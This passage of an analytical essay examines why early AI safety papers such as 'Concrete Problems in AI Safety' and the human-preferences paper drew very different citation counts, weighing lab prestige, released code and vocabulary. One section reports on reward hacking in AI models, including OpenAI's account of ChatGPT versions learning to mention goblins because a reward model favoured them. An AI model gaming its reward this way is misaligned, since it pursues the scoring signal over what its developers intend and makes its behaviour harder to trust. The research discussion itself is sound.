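Raff had picked many of the papers because they interested him, so they may not be typical. A larger problem is that authors decide whether to release code. They are more likely to tidy it up for a paper they expect others to use, and that paper would probably have done well anyway. Popularity can also lead to more code, because volunteers write code for popular papers. An analyst who counts any available code, whoever wrote it, will therefore find that famous papers have more of it, even if code doesn't attract readers.

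Raff's study also suggests that comparisons of the core papers' citations could depend on the choice of index and statistical model. Before turning to machine learning, he reanalysed data on whether successful replication goes with more citations in psychology, economics and social science. With a simple statistical model, he found a strong relationship using counts from Semantic Scholar but no significant one using counts from Google Scholar, even though the counts for individual papers were largely consistent between the two. Raff attributed the discrepancy to the model, which pooled fields with very different citation rates, so small differences between the indexes could change the result.

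Comparing the core papers with each other raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A paper about training language models belongs to a much larger and faster-growing literature than one about off switches, so it would have more citations even if both were equally popular with their own readers.

### The ten papers compared

The next table lists the core papers' laboratories and code alongside the latest citation totals given earlier. "None known" means there is no well-known official release, though an author may have put code on a personal page.

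| Core paper | Company laboratory | Official code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Google Brain, OpenAI | No method to release | about 5,000 (Google Scholar) |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | None | None known | – |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind | None known | – |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | OpenAI, through Abbeel only | None known | 183 (probably Semantic Scholar) |
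| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI, DeepMind | RL-Teacher | 4,803 (Semantic Scholar) |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | OpenAI, through Abbeel only | None known | – |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | DeepMind | The test worlds | – |
| *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI | None known | – |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | DeepMind | No method to release | – |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | OpenAI | Training code for language models | – |

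Even with all ten totals, a statistical test would struggle. The usual choice is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same papers, such as their order by citations and their order by the prestige of the laboratory. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. With ten papers, the correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, which means unrelated orderings would produce a correlation that strong, in either direction, less than one time in twenty. The squared differences would have to add up to 58 or less, compared with an average of 165 for unrelated orderings. With only three totals, no result could be significant, because three papers have six possible orders and a perfect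 match would happen by luck one time in six.

Ranking laboratories by prestige is also rather arbitrary. Sorting the papers into two groups avoids the ranking, but the result then depends on how the analyst treats Pieter Abbeel's affiliations. Seven papers come mainly from company laboratories and three from Berkeley. If the three Berkeley papers were the least cited, that would be fairly convincing, since it would happen by luck only 1 time in 120. But Abbeel also listed OpenAI as an affiliation on two of the three. If those two count as company papers, only CIRL is left in the other group, and it would come last by luck 1 time in 10, which is too often for the test to show anything.

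The effect of released code is even harder to separate from the effect of the laboratory, because all three papers with official code have company authors and there is no Berkeley paper with code to compare them with. Adding other safety papers would help only if enough of them had released code. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that only one met a standard for transparency and disclosure. Meeting that standard isn't the same as releasing code, and with so few papers the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%, but the result suggests that a useful sample would have to be much larger than ten.

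*Concrete Problems* has about 5,000 citations without any code, so a paper can become very well known without it. The preferences paper has about 26 times as many citations as *The Off-Switch Game*. Even if the laboratory's name caused all of the fivefold gap that Färber and Tampakis found for company papers, another factor of about five would remain. That gap is an average, so a single paper could gain more from the name. But *The Off-Switch Game* had OpenAI's name on it too, which makes the laboratory an even weaker explanation for the difference.

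Code probably explains little of the remaining factor. OpenAI released RL-Teacher in August 2017, two months after the preprint, and it may well have helped people who wanted to train simulated robots, but it was of little use to someone training a chatbot in 2023. Most of the citations seem likely to have come after language models took off, when people needed different code. The code released with the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues was closer to what they needed, but it would have given them a more direct reason to cite that paper than the 2017 preprint.

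The laboratory's money may have mattered more than its name. OpenAI employed several of the people who had developed the preferences method, paid for the computers to try it on text, and later released ChatGPT. Without that, the 2017 paper might have remained one of many on teaching simulated robots. None of this depended on readers seeing "OpenAI" or "DeepMind" on the paper's first page. A prestige effect like those measured at WSDM and the IETF would have worked mainly in the first year or two, when people were deciding whether to read the paper.

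Prestige is a better explanation for *Concrete Problems*. The three uncertainty papers examined earlier all cited it as motivation. They could have cited many other sources for the claim that overconfident models are dangerous, but a paper from Google and OpenAI is easy to remember and unlikely to bother a reviewer. Researchers who use the preferences method have less choice, because they have to cite the people who developed it, wherever those people worked. If names matter most when people aren't looking closely, as at the IETF, they should affect motivation citations more than method citations. Nobody seems to have tested this on the core papers.

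A dated citation total for *AI Safety Gridworlds* would be the most useful addition to the table, because the paper had DeepMind's name and free code but companies didn't build products on it. If its total were closer to that of *The Off-Switch Game* than to that of the preferences paper, a famous laboratory and free code would clearly not be enough for a high total.

### A similar agenda from MIRI

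In 2016 MIRI published its own list of machine learning problems, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. It is a natural comparison for *Concrete Problems* because neither paper came with code, but only *Concrete Problems* had the names of two famous laboratories. The MIRI paper sets out eight topics, several of which overlap with the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Its "impact measures" are ways to stop a system causing side effects, and "informed oversight" is the problem of how a person can judge the work of a system that is hard to follow. Some of the topics came out of conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

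Taylor and colleagues and *Concrete Problems* cover one almost identical topic. *Concrete Problems* calls it robustness to distributional shift. Taylor and colleagues call it "inductive ambiguity identification" and write that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". They illustrate it with an old story, which they call a parable, about an army program trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had only learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud and ask about that case.

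No dated citation total is available for the MIRI agenda. Even if it had a tenth as many citations as *Concrete Problems*, the laboratories' names would be only one possible reason. Taylor and colleagues say they chose broader, less explored topics and spent less time on areas where researchers could build on existing work. *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments that a student could start the following week, while Taylor and colleagues sought guarantees that they admit may seem extreme for ordinary machine learning, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

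The two agendas also addressed different readers. Taylor and colleagues bring up Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on their first page of argument and say that solutions must work for systems far more capable than any that existed, while Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of theirs. The different names for the same problem may have mattered as well. The MIRI agenda came out after *Concrete Problems*, which it cites, so anyone who wanted a general reference for AI safety already had one.

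Many academics thought of alignment as a fringe subject, and MIRI was the organisation most closely associated with it. A low citation count for MIRI's agenda could therefore mean that Google's and OpenAI's names attracted readers, or that MIRI's name put them off. An agenda by four researchers at an ordinary university would be a better comparison for testing whether Google's and OpenAI's names attracted readers.

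### Two papers by Dan Hendrycks

The two robustness papers that Steinhardt apparently mentioned when he criticised Riedel and Deibel's database, however, seem to be evidence against lab prestige raising citations. Both came out in 2019 with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The one on common corruptions had four times as many citations as the other, AugMix, even though only AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind.

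The two papers share a first author and a year, but they do different jobs. The common corruptions paper is a benchmark that damages standard photographs with blur, noise, fog and so on, and measures how much worse a classifier becomes. AugMix is a training method that makes classifiers more resistant to such damage. Everyone who tests a method on a benchmark cites it, including researchers developing competing methods. The AugMix paper tested its method on the damaged photographs, and Ovadia and colleagues used them to compare ways of measuring uncertainty.

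The papers also differed in age. The common corruptions preprint came out in March 2019 and the AugMix preprint in December. If the comment dates from December 2020, when the database appeared, the first had been available for about 21 months and the second for 12. A new paper's citations usually start slowly and speed up. If the monthly number rises steadily from zero, the total grows with the square of the paper's age, and (21 / 12)² is about 3.1. Age alone could therefore account for most of a fourfold gap.

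After accounting for the papers' ages and types, we can learn very little from this example about how DeepMind's name affected citations. The benchmark has four times as many citations as AugMix. If the name doubled AugMix's citations, the benchmark would have had eight times as many without it.

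## Did familiar vocabulary help the papers spread?

Amodei and his co-authors deliberately left superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems* and described accidents in words that machine learning researchers mostly knew already. That choice might explain some of the citations. Someone who wanted to say that overconfident models are dangerous could cite a paper about "distributional shift" without making reviewers suspicious, whereas citing a book about superintelligent machines might have. This explanation also fits Hadfield-Menell's complaint that machine learning researchers had engaged shallowly with CIRL because it cited Bostrom.

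But the core papers also introduced terms that few people had seen before. If familiar vocabulary helped, the old terms should have helped the papers spread more than the new ones did.

### Which terms were new?

Inverse reinforcement learning, safe exploration and distributional shift were established topics by 2016, though much of the work on distributional shift went by other names, such as "covariate shift".

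In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) list the surveys they found on each topic, which gives a rough check on the dates. For safe exploration, they list the 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. For interruptibility, they list "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper that Armstrong co-wrote the year before *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so the idea is a little older than the term "interruptibility". The earliest of their four entries on value alignment, including the MIRI agenda, are from 2016.

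| Term | Core paper | Earlier use | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Ng and Russell, 2000 | Established |
| Safe exploration | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Survey of safe reinforcement learning, 2015 | Established |
| Distributional shift | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Work on covariate shift | Established, under several names |
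| Value alignment | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | A few writers on AI risk | Little used |
| Interruptibility | *Safely Interruptible Agents* | "Corrigibility", 2015 | New word for a recent idea |
| Reward hacking | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "Wireheading", for one form of it | Little used |
| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | None known | Probably new |

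A list of surveys can't prove that nobody used a term earlier. A new term can also be easy to understand. Someone who trains agents can guess roughly what "reward hacking" means because it combines two ordinary words, while "corrigibility" needs a definition. So the hypothesis that familiar vocabulary helped the papers spread might hold for some of the new terms too, which makes it harder to test.

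### Counts up to 2019

The main aim of Juric and colleagues was to count papers on each topic, from 1985 to 2019.

 

They adjusted their search terms on Scopus, a large index of mostly peer-reviewed work, until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Then they ran the same searches on Web of Science and Google Scholar.

Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, and adversarial robustness also grew strongly, while reward hacking and interruptibility stayed small. The two topics that grew have more familiar names, but neither name is among the terms in the table. Juric and colleagues searched for two of the table's three established terms, safe exploration and distributional shift, and both were still small topics. Value alignment, a little-used term, grew quickly from what they call "relative obscurity". They plot the yearly numbers without listing them, so the sizes are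 hard to compare exactly.

The searches also treated the terms differently. A paper on safe exploration counted only if it contained "AI", so the search could miss one that mentioned only "reinforcement learning". Distributional shift had to appear with "artificial intelligence" and with either "generalization" or "safety", but CSET had dropped the term from its own search because it was too common. The search for reward hacking also accepted "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", so it measured interest in the idea more than use of the phrase. The 90% purity figure means that most of the results were right, but the searches could still have missed many relevant papers.

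The keywords suggest that interpretability was so large partly because it included work on older techniques. "Decision trees" appeared as a keyword 1,017 times in the collection and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, and people had worked on making such models understandable long before 2016. Papers on these techniques would have added to the total even if no one had written *Concrete Problems*.

Juric and colleagues classified searches for "superintelligence" with "risk" as AI ethics, not technical safety. The ethics papers appeared most often in journals such as *AI and Society* and *Ethics and Information Technology*, and the technical ones in journals such as *Expert Systems with Applications*. Authors could evidently publish on superintelligence, but probably in journals where fewer machine learning researchers would see their work.

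### "Reward hacking" after 2019

The phrase "reward hacking" no longer looks rare, though no published count seems to cover 2025 and 2026. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a way to detect reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns models trained on answers that a program can check, cites at least ten works with the phrase in their titles. It also cites at least four others whose titles use "Goodhart", "reward misspecification" or "reward gaming" for the same problem or a closely related one.

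The phrase "reward hacking" has also spread to new subjects. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies it to references that language models invent. The paper cites the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models and added "reward-hacking corrections" to its coding index in August 2026.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) brings the number of 2026 papers with "reward hacking" in their titles to four. None of the four titles contains "scalable oversight", so they don't show whether that term has spread too. They also don't show how common "reward hacking" is across machine learning, because all four papers are about reward hacking or something close to it. The share of each year's machine learning papers with each phrase in the title or abstract would show both.

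Reward hacking also became more visible. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as observing that it was increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. The paper also retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. Engineers who deal with this behaviour need a name for it, whether or not the name was familiar in 2016.

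Papers on reward hacking don't necessarily need to cite *Concrete Problems* (2016). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and three colleagues, formally defines the term, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites that paper. In the extreme case, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", an idea becomes so well known that people stop citing its source. Nobody has measured how far this has happened to *Concrete Problems*.

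The terminology took time to settle, and *IR³* (2026) lists the paper by Skalse and his colleagues twice, as "reward gaming" in the conference version and "reward hacking" in the preprint. Although the content is the same under both names, comparing the citations to each title would be a poor test of whether the name mattered, because people often copy a reference from wherever they found it, and the counts would mostly reflect which version they came across.

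### Safety work under other names

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, shows how much safety research does without the core papers' newer terms. They found 2,666 papers in two databases and 117 more by following references, then read and filtered them down to 383. To map the vocabulary, they linked terms that appeared in the same title or abstract, keeping only terms found in at least ten papers. The map had four clusters:

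- people and society, with terms such as trust, accountability and safety assurance
- safe reinforcement learning, mainly the control of agents under constraints
- supervised learning, mainly classifiers that cope with noise and unusual data
- adversarial attacks and defences

None of the four focuses on reward hacking, oversight or interruptibility. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by type of risk, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on corrigibility and on agents that bypass their reward signals.

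Their labels show how easily a search for the core papers' terms could miss related work. They put changing data under "non-stationary distributions" and give training language models with human feedback as an example of work on "lack of control enforcement".

Some of the pattern comes from their method. Every database result had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favours robustness research. They also rejected papers with no stated need for safe AI, so they would have missed safety-relevant work by authors who never mentioned safety. Their search ended in November 2023, before much of the recent work on reward hacking.

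Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the clusters as a continuation of older engineering traditions, such as control theory and reliability engineering. If they are right, familiar words may have helped engineers recognise their own work in *Concrete Problems*, though those engineers already had their own literature to cite.

### Does jargon cost citations?

Studies of other fields give conflicting answers. *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 articles on caves, which biologists, geologists and others study. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title.

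Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, found a similar pattern in 64,813 philosophy articles, using rare words as a stand-in for jargon. Simpler titles were associated with about 0.9 more citations after ten years, when the average article had 6.45. He suggested that difficult titles might put readers off, or that specialised articles might interest fewer people however they are worded, but his data couldn't separate the two explanations. The cave study can't separate them either, because it also found only a correlation, although its title is worded as a causal claim.

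Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015), in *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, found that abstracts with fewer common or easy words were cited more. They studied more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines, none of them computer science. They suspected that search engines explained the result, since a long abstract full of specific terms is easier to find.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because a term can be rare in general English but common in a field, as "inverse reinforcement learning" is in robotics. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for academic authors, recommends the terms that appear most often in the related literature. These terms may be obscure to other readers.

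Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, come closest to testing this distinction, and they report computer science separately. They scored how strongly each word w belongs to a field f:

log(P(w | f) / P(w)) / −log P(w, f)

P(w | f) is how often the word occurs in the field's abstracts, P(w) is how often it occurs overall, and P(w, f) is the probability that the word and the field occur together. A score of 1 means a perfect association and 0 means none. They counted a word as jargon if it scored above 0.1. They also used a language model to separate the meanings of common words, so that "kernel" could count as jargon with one meaning in work on operating systems and with another in work on crops.

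A study of 556,330 computer science abstracts found that papers tended to be cited less when their abstracts used more specialised words, but more when they used more common words with specialised meanings. On the usual reading of the study's model, ten percentage points more specialised words corresponds to about 8% fewer citations, and ten points more common words with specialised meanings to about 7% more. "Corrigibility" seems to be a specialised word, while "reward", "policy" and "exploration" seem to be common words with specialised meanings.

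Both kinds of jargon were associated with citations from a narrower range of subfields. That would fit papers that were cited often in machine learning but rarely by ethics researchers, although the difference in subject matter could produce the same result. Lucy and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causes. They also scored only single words, so their results don't cover phrases like "reward hacking".

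Wording leaves much of the variation in citation counts unexplained. *Originality in scientific titles and abstracts can predict citation count* (2025) reports that papers whose titles and abstracts span more varied meanings are cited more, but this measure and a paper's field together explained only about 13% of the variation.

### Familiar words or large fields?

A fair test of whether familiar vocabulary helped a paper spread has to compare citation rates within each field rather than total citations, because a familiar term usually belongs to a field that many people already work in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of 10,000 papers on distributional shift cite *Concrete Problems*, while half of 100 papers on interruptibility cite *Safely Interruptible Agents*. *Concrete Problems* gets 200 citations and *Safely Interruptible Agents* gets 50, although researchers in the smaller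 field are 25 times as likely to cite their paper.

The same difficulty affects *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025), which found that papers built on concepts central to economics had more citations. Readers may find such papers easier to follow, but many economists also study those concepts, so more people have reason to cite the papers.

New terms may even have an advantage over familiar ones, because they give people a reason to cite one paper in particular. Someone who used "scalable oversight" in 2018 had few sources to cite besides *Concrete Problems*, but dozens of papers would do for distributional shift, a term Amodei and colleagues didn't invent. Familiar terms may still help people find a paper and feel comfortable citing it. *Concrete Problems* used both kinds, which may have helped it spread.

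The ten titles offer only a weak test of whether familiar vocabulary helped. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" consists entirely of familiar words and "The Off-Switch Game" is plain English, yet the first has about 26 times as many citations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has thousands of citations, although many machine learning researchers didn't yet use the term "AI safety". A dated total for CIRL would help, because its title contains the name of an established research area. A low total would show that familiar words in a title are not enough.

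### Separating wording from topic

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) uses a method that could be adapted for the core papers. It measures the spread of marker words associated with language models. To check whether new topics alone explained the rise, the analysis paired each of 16,687 abstracts from 2026 with the abstract from 2018 to 2022 in the same journal that had the most similar title. The markers appeared in 60.1% of the new abstracts and 26.0% of their older partners, a gap of 34.1 percentage points, compared with 34.0 points without matching. If new topics had caused the rise, matching should have made the gap much smaller. Many matches were loose, with a median similarity of 0.19 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the closest quarter still had a gap of 31.3 points.

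A similar study of safety vocabulary would need four steps:

1. Choose an idea with rival names, such as "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "wireheading".
2. Collect papers on it from 2016 to 2019 and hide the names, so that a program can compare the topics without seeing the wording.
3. Pair papers that use different names but are otherwise as alike as possible in topic, year, venue and type of laboratory.
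4. Compare each pair's citations after the same number of years, separately for each audience.

Reward hacking was still a small topic in 2019, so the shortage of early papers would be a problem. Authors also choose words to suit the readers they expect, so two papers matched on topic could still have been written for different readers.

Researchers could avoid this by running an experiment. They would write two versions of the same abstracts, one in established terms and one in new terms, and show each participant one version at random. They would then ask participants whether they would open the paper and whether they would cite it for a given claim. If 30% would open one version and 40% the other, about 350 responses to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenters would have to invent the new terms, because most machine learning researchers have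 probably heard of reward hacking by now.
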